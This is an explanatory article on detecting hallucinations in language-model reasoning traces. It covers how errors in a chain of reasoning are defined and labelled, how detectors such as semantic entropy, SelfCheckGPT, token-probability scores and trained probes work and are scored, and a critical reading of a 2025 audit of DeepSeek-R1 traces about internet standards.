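# Detecting Hallucinations in Multi-Step Reasoning: Auditing the Text Compared with Circuit Tracing

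## What is a hallucination in a chain of reasoning, and how is a detector scored?

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It sometimes writes fluent statements that are false or unsupported by its sources, which researchers call hallucinations. A hallucination detector scores how likely a piece of model output is to be wrong. Researchers developed most detectors on short factual answers, such as a name or a date. But many newer models, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o-series, write a long passage of reasoning before answering.

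Researchers disagree about whether the older detectors work on such passages. In *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) concluded that existing detectors are less reliable and less interpretable than researchers had assumed, especially when the reasoning takes many steps. They also claimed that auditing the text alone attributes errors more interpretably than circuit tracing, a technique from the AI company Anthropic that follows the computation inside a model and therefore needs its parameters. Testing either claim requires a definition of an error in a chain of reasoning and a method for scoring detectors, and papers differ on both.

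### Traces, steps and claims

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes between the question and its final answer. A reasoning model is a model trained to write long traces. A step is a unit of a trace, such as a sentence or a line of calculation. A claim is a single statement that can be true or false. A step may contain several claims or none, as in "Wait, let me check that."

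The boundary between steps is a matter of convention. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) treats every sentence as a step. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a set of 3,400 mathematical solutions in which experts marked the first mistake. A language model re-divided each solution into steps, because the blank lines in the originals cut some into fragments and left others as long paragraphs.

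Traces are much longer than the answers they lead to. In the 2025 audit, which drew its questions from internet technical standards, traces that ended in a hallucinated answer to a soundly posed question averaged 1,409 tokens, while the answers averaged 211. These traces contained about 53 claims each, of which nearly seven were false. Traces that ended in a correct answer also contained some false claims, an average of 0.25 among 37. Much of a trace may also be unnecessary. *Reasoning Denoiser* (2026) reports that 73.0% of the steps that the model Qwen3-8B wrote on a 2024 mathematics competition were irrelevant or repetitive.

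Checking a short answer only requires comparing it with a reference. In a reasoning trace, an error may appear a thousand tokens before the answer, and later steps may build on it or correct it. Coherent reasoning around an error also makes it more persuasive. With this danger in mind, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models*, define a reasoning hallucination as a logically coherent but factually incorrect trace that leads to a persuasive, faulty conclusion. Because this definition requires a faulty conclusion, it leaves out the "procedural hallucination" described in the survey *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), in which every statement is true but the model reached it by flawed reasoning or without evidence.

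A wider definition covers both. A reasoning hallucination is a false or unsupported claim, or an invalid inference, inside a trace, whether or not the final answer is wrong. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses a similar criterion, under which a piece of reasoning contains an error if any stated result is factually false or does not follow from the results it depends on.

### One problem, four faulty traces

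An invented problem shows how much depends on the definition of a hallucination. The problem asks for the cost of a course of tablets when a patient takes one €3 tablet a day from 20 February to 10 March 2024 inclusive. Since 2024 was a leap year, February had 29 days, so the course lasts 20 days and costs €60.

| Step | Correct trace | False premise | Invalid inference | Error later corrected | Right answer, wrong reasoning |
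|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | February has 29 days | February has 28 days | February has 29 days | February has 29 days | February has 28 days |
| 2 | 20th to 29th: 10 days | 20th to 28th: 9 days | 29 − 20 = 9 days | 29 − 20 = 9 days | 20th to 28th: 9 days |
| 3 | March: 10 days | March: 10 days | March: 10 days | March: 10 days | March: 10 days |
| 4 | 20 days in all | 19 days in all | 19 days in all | Wait, the 20th counts too: 10 days in February | 19 days in all |
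| 5 | 20 tablets | 19 tablets | 19 tablets | 10 + 10 = 20 tablets | One extra to start with: 20 tablets |
| 6 | €60 | €57 | €57 | €60 | €60 |

The false-premise trace makes one mistake about the calendar, and every later step follows from the ones before it. The invalid-inference trace has the calendar right, but it subtracts 20 from 29, which leaves out the 20th. The corrected trace also leaves out the 20th, then fixes the count in step 4. The last trace gives February too few days, so its count is one day short, but it also adds an extra tablet without justification, which happens to cancel the error.

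Four plausible labelling rules give four different pictures of these traces:

| Rule | False premise | Invalid inference | Error later corrected | Right answer, wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the final answer wrong? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Which steps state a false result? | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 | 2, 4, 5, 6 | 2 | 1, 2, 4 |
| Which steps contain a mistake of their own? | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1, 5 |
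| Which steps are at or after the first mistake? | 1–6 | 2–6 | 2–6 | 1–6 |

An answer-level label marks the two traces that end in €60 as free of hallucination. *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping* (2026) calls hallucination "ultimately an answer-level property" because a model may vary its working while its answer stays the same. Labelling by answer is a reasonable choice for someone who only needs the price, but a poor one for anyone who intends to rely on the working.

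The claim-level labels in the second row miss the groundless step 5 of the last trace, because "20 tablets" is true. They would catch it if the claim were "19 days need 20 tablets". *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how benchmarks for hallucination detection differ, makes the general point that a claim-level score depends on how the text is divided, and that labels on whole responses, on marked stretches of text and on single claims pose different prediction problems. Scores for one type of label are not directly comparable with scores for another.

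Most of the disagreement over step labels concerns the steps after the first mistake. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) separates native errors, which lie within a step, from accumulation errors, where a valid step rests on a false premise. Step 2 of the false-premise trace is an accumulation error, because it correctly counts nine days from the 20th to the 28th but relies on a false premise. Zheng and colleagues avoid the difficulty by labelling only the earliest error. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) had people re-label about 700 steps, found that the great majority of disagreements were about steps after an initial error, and discarded all such steps from their data. Alvarez and Baheri (2026), in *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, count every step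 after the first error as incorrect. This rule, shown in the last row of the table, labels even the step that repairs the error in the corrected trace as a mistake.

In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) use two rules to label steps in traces like these. A step is incorrect if it builds on an earlier mistake, and correct if it fixes the mistake or starts a sound new approach. Neither rule covers step 3 of the corrected trace. They also tested process reward models, which are detectors that score each step, on solutions with correct final answers. One of them, MathShepherd-PRM-7B, accepted 79% of the solutions with no error but only 27% of those with a corrected error. That low acceptance rate is a failure if the detector is meant to predict bad outcomes, but not if it is meant to find any false step, because it should then flag those solutions.

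The labels diverge just as much on real traces. In the 2026 streaming study, a language model labelled the traces of another, small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. It marked 48.33% of final answers as hallucinated, but only 13.74% of steps as introducing an error. At 27.64% of steps, it marked the reasoning up to that point as wrong overall. People checked only a sample of these labels, so the exact rates are somewhat uncertain, but the gaps between them are too wide for labelling errors to explain.

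Models often reach the right answer with wrong reasoning on hard problems. In *ProcessBench*, experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of the correctly answered grade-school problems and in 51.8% of the correctly answered problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level set. The solutions came from Qwen and LLaMA models released in 2024 or earlier. Stronger models may well have different rates, but the rate rose with difficulty for every model in the benchmark.

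### What a detector is allowed to read

Detectors also differ in the access they need. A black-box detector uses only the model's input and output text, including repeated samples. A grey-box detector also uses the model's probabilities for its output tokens. A white-box detector can also use the model's weights, attention and activations (the numbers the network computes at each layer). A probe, a small classifier trained on activations, is a white-box detector.

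*Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* (2026) and *OpenHalDet* (2026) divide the methods in the same way. *OpenHalDet* counts semantic entropy, a measure of how far repeated answers differ in meaning, as grey-box. Zhao and colleagues, however, call methods that use output probabilities "black-box" and probes on activations "gray-box", and reserve "white-box" for their own circuit analysis. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) has only two classes and puts token probabilities in the white-box one. The same token probability can therefore be black-box, grey-box or white-box depending on the paper, so a claim that "white-box detectors beat grey-box ones" means little unless we know what each detector reads.

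### Detecting, locating, attributing

Finding an error involves more than one task, as the two traces that end in €57 also show. Detection means flagging that something is wrong, which a detector does by giving both traces a high score. Location means identifying the step that contains the error, which is step 1 in the false-premise trace and step 2 in the other. Attribution means giving the cause of the error.

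A cause can lie in the text or in the model's computation. Black-box attribution looks for causes in the text, where one can trace the €57 back through 19 tablets and 19 days to a February of 28 days. The text doesn't show why the model wrote 28. That depends on the model's computation, which circuit tracing aims to uncover.

A detector's success at one task is no evidence that it will succeed at the next. According to Alvarez and Baheri, most existing detectors give a whole output a single score and do not find its first error. Belikova and Rykov treat detection as determining whether an error occurs, where it occurs, and what type it is. They do not cover the causes of hallucination.

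### How to score a detector

A detector gives each case a score and flags those that score above a threshold chosen by the user. The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of wrong cases it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of correct cases it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

The most common summary is AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. It equals the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen wrong case above a randomly chosen correct one, so 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is a perfect ranking. FPR@95 is the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the errors, so lower is better.

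Neither measure takes account of how common errors are. Precision does: it is the share of alarms that point to a real error. AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, averages precision over all levels of recall. Precision depends on the base rate, the share of cases that are wrong before one applies any detector. With base rate π, true positive rate TPR and false positive rate FPR,

precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR).

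If 10 of 1,000 steps are wrong, the base rate is 1%. A detector that gives only two scores, high and low, might give the high score to 9 of the 10 wrong steps and 99 of the 990 correct ones. If one wrong step and one correct step are drawn at random, the wrong one scores higher in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of draws and ties in 18%. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is 90%. But if the detector flags every step with a high score, it flags 108 steps, of which only 9 are wrong, so its precision is 8.3%. With 500 wrong steps and 500 correct ones, the same detector would still have an AUROC of 90%, and its precision would also be 90%.

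The other two measures show the weakness. The AUPR is about 8% at the low base rate and 86% at the balanced one. The FPR@95 is 100%, because catching at least 95% of the ten wrong steps means catching all ten, and with only two scores available, that requires flagging every step.

Errors are this rare in some datasets. In the step-level data of Zhao and colleagues, 6.6% of steps are wrong in a set of school mathematics problems, 1.2% in a set of arithmetic expressions and 0.2% in a set of logical expressions. Their detector reached an AUROC of 92.47% on the arithmetic set, with an AUPR of 28.92% and an FPR@95 of 37.09%. At the FPR@95 threshold, the detector would catch about 11 of the 12 wrong steps in every 1,000 but also flag about 366 correct ones, so only about one alarm in 33 would be a real error.

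A low AUPR does not necessarily mean a detector failed, because the score expected by chance depends on the base rate. On the arithmetic steps, a dummy classifier that ignored their content scored 1.20%, so the detector's 28.92% is about 24 times the chance score. On the logical expressions, the detector had an AUROC of 75.87% and an AUPR of 0.97%, against 0.25% for the dummy classifier. It did better than chance there, but its signal was far too weak to act on.

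The choice of label changes a detector's score even on the same traces. On the DeepSeek traces described above, random guessing would give an AUPR of about 48% with answer-level labels and about 14% with step-level labels.

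## How do detectors for short factual answers work?

Different detectors for short factual answers look for disagreement between repeated answers, low probabilities on the answer's tokens, patterns in the model's activations that indicate error, or a lack of outside evidence. Each of these signs appears only when errors arise in a certain way, and several of the methods also need the answer to be short.

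### Disagreement between repeated answers

A model that has not learned the answer to a question may answer differently each time. Semantic entropy measures that variation. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced the method, and *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) developed it further.

The method first samples several answers to one question, typically ten. It puts two answers in the same cluster if each entails the other in the context of the question, which a second language model decides. It then computes the entropy of the clusters,

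H = −Σ p(c) log p(c),

where p(c) is the probability that an answer falls in cluster c. H is zero when all the answers mean the same thing, and it grows as they spread over more meanings.

Clustering keeps differences in wording from counting as uncertainty. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) over the three wordings, but 0.33 over the two meanings. Their method is grey-box because it calculates p(c) from token probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues added a black-box version that performed about as well, in which p(c) is the share of sampled answers in the cluster.

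The tablet problem shows what the black-box version can and can't detect. Suppose we ask only for the number of tablets, and ten samples give "20" six times, "19" three times and "21" once. Then

H = −(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.90 nats.

Now suppose the model gives February 28 days in all ten samples and answers "19" each time. The answers form one cluster with p = 1, so H = 0, which is the lowest possible score even though every answer is wrong.

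Long answers cause the opposite problem. Suppose we ask for full working and get ten correct solutions, each with a detail that the others lack. One mentions the leap year, another counts in weeks, and another adds the daily price. No two solutions entail each other, so each forms its own cluster, and H is log 10 = 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten samples. Ten different wrong solutions would also score 2.30, so the score doesn't distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones here.

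This problem can affect even a one-sentence answer. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, one sample gave 1998 and two gave 1 October 1998. The method treated these as different meanings and wrongly flagged the answer.

Semantic entropy gives a repeated mistake a score of zero because Farquhar and colleagues designed it to catch "confabulations", which are wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They excluded systematic failures of reasoning and errors that a model has learned from false training data. According to *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024), semantic entropy measures the spread of meanings under one fixed model (aleatoric uncertainty). It leaves out uncertainty about whether that model is the right one (epistemic uncertainty), which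 is much harder to estimate.

For longer text, Farquhar and colleagues turned the passage into questions with short answers. They split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims and had a language model write questions that each claim would answer. They then sampled three new answers to each question and averaged the entropy over the questions for each claim. Resampling whole sentences would not have worked, because a new sentence might describe the person's family where the original described their profession.

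The early results were good. With a 30-billion-parameter model, Kuhn and colleagues reported an AUROC of 83% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 77% on CoQA, where the model answers from a passage. Simply counting the distinct meanings gave 79% and 66%. Across 30 pairings of model and dataset, Farquhar and colleagues reported an average AUROC of 79.0%, against 69.1% for entropy over wordings and 68.7% for a trained probe.

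SelfCheckGPT also compares repeated answers, but it scores each sentence of one response separately. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, compared each sentence with N further responses to the same prompt, on the assumption that learned facts recur across samples while invented ones vary. They tried five ways of making the comparison. One uses an entailment model and averages the probability that a sample contradicts the sentence:

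S(i) = (1/N) Σ P(sample n contradicts sentence i).

Another version asks a language model whether each sample supports the sentence, counts "no" as 1 and "yes" as 0, and averages the results. If 15 of 20 samples fail to support a sentence, the sentence scores 0.75. This version also penalises a true detail that the other samples omit. A version that needs less compute scores words by how often they occur in the samples. *SelfCheck-Eval* extends this idea by pooling the counts of words with similar meanings.

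Manakul and colleagues tested the method on 1,908 sentences from biographies written by GPT-3 and reported considerably higher AUPR than token-probability methods achieved. But 73% of those sentences contained errors, so random guessing would score about 73%. Average token probability scored 83%, about 10 points better than guessing.

### Low token probabilities

Token-probability methods need only one response. Manakul and colleagues explain the idea with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model is likely to put most of its probability on "footballer". After "John Smith is a", it has little relevant information, so the probability spreads over many professions and the chosen word is more likely to be false.

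The basic score for a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it. Adding these scores over an answer penalises length. If every token has a probability of 0.9, ten tokens total 1.05 and a hundred total 10.5. Most methods therefore take the average, and perplexity is the exponential of that average.

An average can hide a single bad token. Suppose 99 tokens each have a probability of 0.99 and one, a wrong date, has 0.05. The average negative log-probability is 0.04, lower than the 0.11 for an answer whose tokens all have a probability of 0.9. Using the maximum instead exposes the date, but it also flags any unusual word, even one that doesn't affect whether the answer is true.

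Claim-conditioned probability (CCP), which Fadeeva and colleagues introduced in 2024, tries to remove uncertainty that has nothing to do with the truth of the claim. At each position, it takes the most likely alternative tokens and uses an entailment model to find those that preserve the claim and those that contradict it. It ignores the rest. The score for a position is

CCP = P(same meaning) / (P(same meaning) + P(contradictory meaning)).

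Suppose a model writes "Marie Curie was born in 1867". After "in", it gives a probability of 0.3 to 1867, 0.1 to other years and 0.6 to places such as Warsaw. The places don't contradict the year, so CCP leaves them out and gives 1867 a value of 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. CCP then multiplies these values over a claim's tokens to get a confidence for the whole claim.

A related method, P(True), prompts the model to judge whether its own answer is true and uses the probability of the reply "true" as the score. In their comparison, Farquhar and colleagues showed the model several of its other sampled answers before prompting it, and the method averaged 69.8%. All these scores depend on the model giving false statements lower probability, so they can miss an error that the model has learned firmly.

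### Patterns in attention and activations

White-box methods look for errors in the computation behind the answer. LLM-Check, which Sriramanan and colleagues introduced in 2024, computes its scores from one response and needs no training. One score uses the attention matrix, which records how much weight each token gives to itself and to every earlier token. Because no token attends to later ones, the matrix is triangular, so its determinant is the product of the weights tokens give to themselves. The score is based on the logarithm of this determinant. A second score applies a similar calculation to the hidden states, the activations that pass from layer to layer.

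The method relies on the assumption that true and hallucinated text leave different patterns in these matrices. This assumption is empirical, and there is no clear reason why the difference should hold for every model or task. For the attention score with Llama-2-7B, *HalluZig* (Samaga, Gonzalez Arroyo and Dey, 2026) quotes the original AUROC of 72.3% on FAVA, a set of annotated passages, compared with 50.1% for SelfCheckGPT's prompting version.

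A trained probe replaces the fixed formula with one learned from examples. In its simplest form, it takes a vector of activations h, often from the last token of the answer, and computes

P(wrong) = σ(w · h + b),

where σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training on labelled right and wrong answers sets the weights w and the constant b. SAPLMA, which Azaria and Mitchell introduced in 2023, is the best-known example. Other probes learn to predict semantic entropy from a single pass. They avoid repeated sampling, but their training target still gives a low score to a consistent mistake.

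A probe could in principle detect a consistent mistake, because its training labels mark which answers are wrong, not just which are uncertain. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that reliable detection is achievable when a detector trains on both correct examples and labelled errors, but is hard in general with correct examples alone. The proof concerns an idealised setting with enough examples, and does not guarantee that a probe trained on trivia will work on medicine. Farquhar and colleagues found that their probe did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset from the test questions.

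### Retrieved evidence

Manakul and colleagues describe systems that pick out the claims in a response, search a database for evidence on each, and predict whether the evidence supports it. This method doesn't depend on the model's uncertainty, so it can catch an error the model repeats every time. For example, a calendar shows that February 2024 had 29 days, even if the model answers 28 in every one of ten samples.

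The method can check a claim only against what the database contains, and each search adds time and cost. It also works better for facts than for inferences. In the invalid-inference trace of the tablet problem, the subtraction 29 − 20 = 9 is correct but is the wrong calculation for this count, and a reference work is unlikely to reveal that error.

### What the re-evaluations found

Most of the early scores depend on automatic labels of whether each answer was correct. Kuhn and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score exceeded 0.3. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that an answer shares, in order, with a reference. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "The capital of France is the city of Paris" shares one word out of nine and scores 0.2, so the rule labels a correct answer as a hallucination. Kuhn and colleagues reported that their findings held under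 other rules, including exact matching, but exact matching also rejects long correct answers like this one.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested how such labels affect the scores. It relabelled answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. On 200 answers, including many where the judge and ROUGE disagreed, the judge's agreement with people was 0.723 and ROUGE's was 0.142. Including so many disputed answers probably makes ROUGE look worse than it would on a random sample.

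With the judge's labels, the AUROC of perplexity for Mistral on NQ-Open, a set of real search queries, fell from 85.2% to 58.4%. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop because it divides by the lower score; relative to the original score, the drop is 31%. Semantic entropy fell less, on average from 78.2% to 71.2% for Mistral, and rose slightly for Llama. The flawed labels had therefore inflated some detectors' scores much more than others.

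Length explains part of the effect. Wrong answers tended to be longer in these experiments, and ROUGE also gives lower scores to long answers that are correct. A detector that responds mainly to length can therefore score well without measuring truth. Eigenscore, which measures how much hidden states vary across repeated answers, had a correlation with length of 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral.

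*The Illusion of Progress* also used length itself as a detector. With the judge's labels and a few example answers in the prompt, the average AUROCs over three datasets were:

| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 77.3% | 73.2% |
| Eigenscore | 74.7% | 69.4% |
| Perplexity | 78.4% | 63.5% |
| Average length of the sampled answers | 72.1% | 71.3% |
| Variation in their length | 75.1% | 61.0% |

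For each model, semantic entropy's average score was only two points higher than that of the better length measure. A new detector should therefore have to beat a word count before anyone credits it with recognising errors, although the small gap doesn't show that semantic entropy merely measures length.

A detector can also score well because of how a benchmark is built. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detectors on six datasets. For four of the datasets, the prompt included both the correct and the hallucinated answer. On one of these, HaluEval, a simple comparison of the two answers' wording reached an AUROC of 98% without access to the model. The paper's own probe, DRIFT, scored 96% on HaluEval, but only 62% when the model wrote its own responses.

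Trained probes did best on HaluBench, where the prompts don't contain the answers. With Llama-3.3-70B, SAPLMA and DRIFT both reached 91%, while SelfCheckGPT scored 54% and average token probability 56%. But the wording comparison scored 77%, so some of the probes' success may come from the text. On RAGTruth, where models answer from retrieved documents, SAPLMA scored 46%. The paper's text gives a range of 43% to 57% for all methods on RAGTruth, but its results table includes a probe at 78%.

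The probes also transferred poorly between datasets. In a separate test, DRIFT scored 80% on HaluBench when trained on HaluBench, but 31%, well below chance, when trained on RAGTruth.

These results and those of Farquhar and colleagues don't settle whether a probe or semantic entropy works better on short answers. Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy beats a probe, and these results seem to show the reverse, but the two comparisons used different datasets. The main results of Hussain and Kantarcioglu also include probes that predict semantic entropy, not semantic entropy computed from sampled answers.

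The evidence on LLM-Check is more consistent. Its hidden-state score averaged 52.0% for Llama and 54.4% for Mistral in *The Illusion of Progress*. *TriLens* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports between 51% and 59% for the method over twelve pairings of model and dataset. LLM-Check therefore does not appear to carry over to short answers. Both re-evaluations used question answering, so the original result on longer passages may still hold.

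### What the 2026 detectors add

Several new detectors use finer signals from a single response. Yang, Gong and colleagues measure how the model's uncertainty changes from layer to layer. They apply the model's output layer to intermediate activations, as if the network ended there, and compute the entropy of the resulting token probabilities. They do this at each layer for the attention output, the output of the feed-forward (MLP) block and the running total that passes between layers. A model with 28 layers gives 84 entropy values, which go into a small trained classifier.

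Their detector reached AUROCs of 81% to 94%, compared with 70% to 83% for SAPLMA, and came first in 11 of the 12 pairings. However, some tests used answers supplied by the dataset rather than produced by the model. One of the datasets was HaluEval, where wording alone can reveal the label. The results therefore show that the detector can separate right from wrong text, but they are weaker evidence that it detects a model's own mistakes.

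Samaga and colleagues turn each layer's strongest attention links into a network of tokens, then track which loops appear and disappear between layers. A classifier trained on labelled examples uses a summary of these changes to detect hallucinations. With Llama-2-7B on FAVA, the best version reached an AUROC of 82.1%, compared with 72.3% for LLM-Check, though LLM-Check was not trained on labelled examples. At a false positive rate of 5%, the new detector caught only 27% of the hallucinated passages, while LLM-Check caught 15%.

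*Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* needs only the text of one response. A separate embedding model converts each token into a vector. The method fits two linear rules for predicting the next vector, one from responses labelled factual and one from responses labelled hallucinated. It flags a new response if the hallucination rule predicts its vectors better than the factual rule does by more than a set threshold. The thresholds used were those that maximised the reported F1 scores (a balance of precision and recall), so those scores are probably optimistic. One of the test sets contained only 32 biographies.

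All three detectors avoid the extra computation of repeated sampling, but they depend on labelled errors that resemble the ones they will be used to detect. Such errors are hard to provide if the training answers are a sentence long and the new ones run to a thousand tokens.

| Family | Answer length | Sampling | Source of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Short enough for two answers to match in meaning | About ten answers to the same question | Spread of meanings under one fixed model |
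| SelfCheckGPT | Can be several sentences, if the samples cover the same facts | Several further responses; 20 in the original test | Disagreement between a sentence and the other samples |
| Token probabilities and CCP | Needs averaging over tokens, or division into claims | One response | Probability the model gives to other tokens; CCP counts only those that bear on the claim |
| LLM-Check | Patterns must stay comparable as length changes | One response | None measured directly; unusual attention or hidden states stand in for it |
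| Trained probes | Similar to the training examples | One response, plus labelled examples for training | Any feature of the activations that separates right from wrong in training |
| Retrieved evidence | Must divide into claims that make sense on their own | One response, plus a search for each claim | Missing or conflicting evidence, whatever the model's own uncertainty |

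## Do those detectors still work on long reasoning traces?

Detectors that compare repeated answers still do much better than chance on reasoning models, but most detectors that look for low probabilities or unusual attention in a single trace do not. Long reasoning may not be the cause, because some of these single-trace detectors also did little better than chance on short answers.

The main case against the older detectors comes from Lu and colleagues, who tested seven of them on traces about internet standards.

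### A test on internet standards

Requests for Comments (RFCs) are the numbered documents in which the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes the specifications of internet protocols. They suit a test of hallucination because each one carries its own date, authors and status, so an answer about it is usually clearly right or wrong. Lu and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 write questions about RFCs and answer each one five times. People and language models then checked the answers against the documents. This produced 1,515 questions with 7,575 answers, in four groups:

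| Group | Type of question | Questions kept | Rule for keeping a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type I | Fixed templates asking for a fact about an RFC, such as its date | 439 of 702 | At least four of the five answers are wrong, and the answers are consistent |
| Type I control | "Why" questions based on true statements | 500 of 540 | All five answers are correct and consistent |
| Type II | "Why" questions containing three false statements | 484 of 863 | At least four answers fail to correct all three |
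| Type II control | Same pool as Type II | 92 of 863 | All five answers correct all three |

Type I stands for facts the model saw in training but did not learn, and Type II for statements absent from its training data. Both labels are assumptions, since DeepSeek has not published R1's training data.

In one Type I case, the question was which RFC was made obsolete by RFC 3866. The trace gives RFC 3866 a false title about email message identifiers, but the document is about language tags in a directory protocol. The trace then includes an invented search result that confirms the false title, and ends with the false conclusion that RFC 3866 made nothing obsolete.

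In a Type II case, the question was why certain network nodes must validate checksums to prevent forgery of an authentication code. The premise is false, because a checksum only guards against accidental damage. This objection appears several times in the trace, but the trace ends with a defense of the premise.

The seven detectors gave these results:

| Detector | AUROC | Accuracy | Recall | Running time |
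|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 85.2% | 79.0% | 81.8% | Days |
| SelfCheckGPT | 71.4% | 54.7% | 76.7% | Hours |
| Logit entropy | 53.1% | 53.2% | 83.8% | Minutes |
| Spectral entropy | 50.1% | 61.6% | 91.8% | Minutes |
| Attention strength | 45.9% | 54.1% | 62.4% | Minutes |
| HDM2 | 45.5% | 36.7% | 32.9% | Minutes |
| CCP | 41.2% | 43.2% | 10.0% | Hours |

LLM-Check scores token probabilities with logit entropy, hidden states with spectral entropy, and attention with attention strength. HDM2 is a separate model trained to evaluate other models' text. Spectral entropy had high recall because it flagged most of the cases at the chosen threshold, but its AUROC was at chance. Semantic entropy did best but took up to two hours for an input of 1,014 tokens.

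### Problems with the comparison

Lu and colleagues write in their introduction that all methods except the best had AUROCs below 55%. That is true of five of them, but SelfCheckGPT scored 71.4%. Semantic entropy scored 85.2%, higher than the 79.0% that Farquhar and colleagues reported for short answers. The datasets differ, so this doesn't show that semantic entropy works better on reasoning. Still, its score is hard to reconcile with a general conclusion that detectors are less reliable than researchers had assumed.

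The conclusion fits the three LLM-Check scores better, but they were already weak on short answers, where LLM-Check scored between 51% and 59% in re-evaluations. We can't tell how much of the failure comes from trace length without a test of the same detectors on short answers about RFCs.

Another difficulty is that DeepSeek-R1 wrote the dataset, but Lu and colleagues ran the detection experiments with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a much smaller model trained on R1's output. For the hidden-state score, they passed each question and its finished answer through the smaller model and recorded its activations. If the text came from R1, the internal scores describe how the smaller model processes R1's writing, not R1's own state when it made the mistake. R1 may have given a low probability to a token that the smaller model rates as likely.

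The same doubt affects the two best detectors, semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT, because Lu and colleagues do not specify which model generated the repeated samples. If it was the smaller one, these detectors were partly measuring whether a second model knew the facts. This would help them detect Type I errors, where R1 keeps giving the same wrong answer but another model might not.

If R1 supplied the samples, the way questions were selected put these detectors at a disadvantage. The rules exclude most questions that R1 got right only some of the time, and comparing answers helps most on those questions. Type I errors resemble the systematic mistakes that semantic entropy was not designed to catch.

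Semantic entropy probably did well anyway because Lu and colleagues sampled and compared short answers to questions about each claim, rather than whole traces. Farquhar and colleagues had applied the same version of the method to biographies. In the RFC 3866 case, a model might always conclude that the document made nothing obsolete, yet give a different title each time someone asks for one. The method can detect the invented title even though the conclusion is stable.

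The Type I questions and their controls also differ in ways unrelated to truth. Type I questions ask for dates, authors and document numbers, while the controls ask for explanations. Type I answers average 211 tokens and control answers average 621, so length alone might separate many of them. The Type I documents go back to RFC 10, but none of the control documents is older than RFC 8484. Samples may well vary more on the date of an obscure document than on the purpose of a recent protocol, whether or not the original answer was correct.

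The Type II groups make a fairer comparison because both contain "why" questions with three false statements, and their answers average 417 and 412 tokens. A separate AUROC for this pair would be more informative than the pooled score, but Lu and colleagues give only one AUROC per detector and do not say which groups it covers.

They don't give the size of the test set either, but the published figures for semantic entropy would fit a set of 19 cases, 11 wrong and 8 correct. If the detector caught 9 of the wrong cases and raised 2 false alarms, its accuracy would be 15/19, or 78.95%, and its recall and F1 would both be 81.82%, exactly as published. Correctly ranking 75 of the 88 possible pairs of a wrong and a correct case would give the published AUROC of 85.23%.

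The figures would fit any multiple of 19 cases equally well. But if there were only 19, the standard error of the AUROC would be about nine points, far more than the reported ±0.55. The other detectors' accuracy, recall and F1 also imply different mixtures of cases, with 58% wrong for semantic entropy, 42% for SelfCheckGPT and 26% for HDM2. Unless some of these figures are averages over several groups, the detectors were not all tested on the same cases.

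One of the explanations for the errors also appears to be backwards. According to Lu and colleagues, the consistency methods were 42.86% accurate on Type I because they mistook correct answers for hallucinations, and 49.04% accurate on the Type II control because they missed repeated errors. But nearly all Type I answers are wrong, and all the Type II control answers are right. If these accuracies are for whole answers, the methods missed errors in Type I and raised false alarms in the control.

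### When a wrong trace looks more certain

Lu and colleagues found that some hallucinated traces had lower semantic entropy than correct ones. Their audit suggests that the model kept returning to the same false claim while trying to correct it, which reduced the variety of meanings. They don't report how often this happened. An AUROC of 85% means that, given one hallucinated and one correct trace, the detector ranks them the wrong way round about 15% of the time, so some cases like these are inevitable.

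The results for CCP suggest a more general problem. Its AUROC of 41.2% is below chance, so wrong cases tended to look more certain than correct ones. In a further experiment, Lu and colleagues compared CCP's average uncertainty in the first and second halves of each output:

| Group | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Type I | 0.352 | 0.295 |
| Type I control | 0.329 | 0.315 |
| Type II | 0.310 | 0.276 |
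| Type II control | 0.290 | 0.254 |

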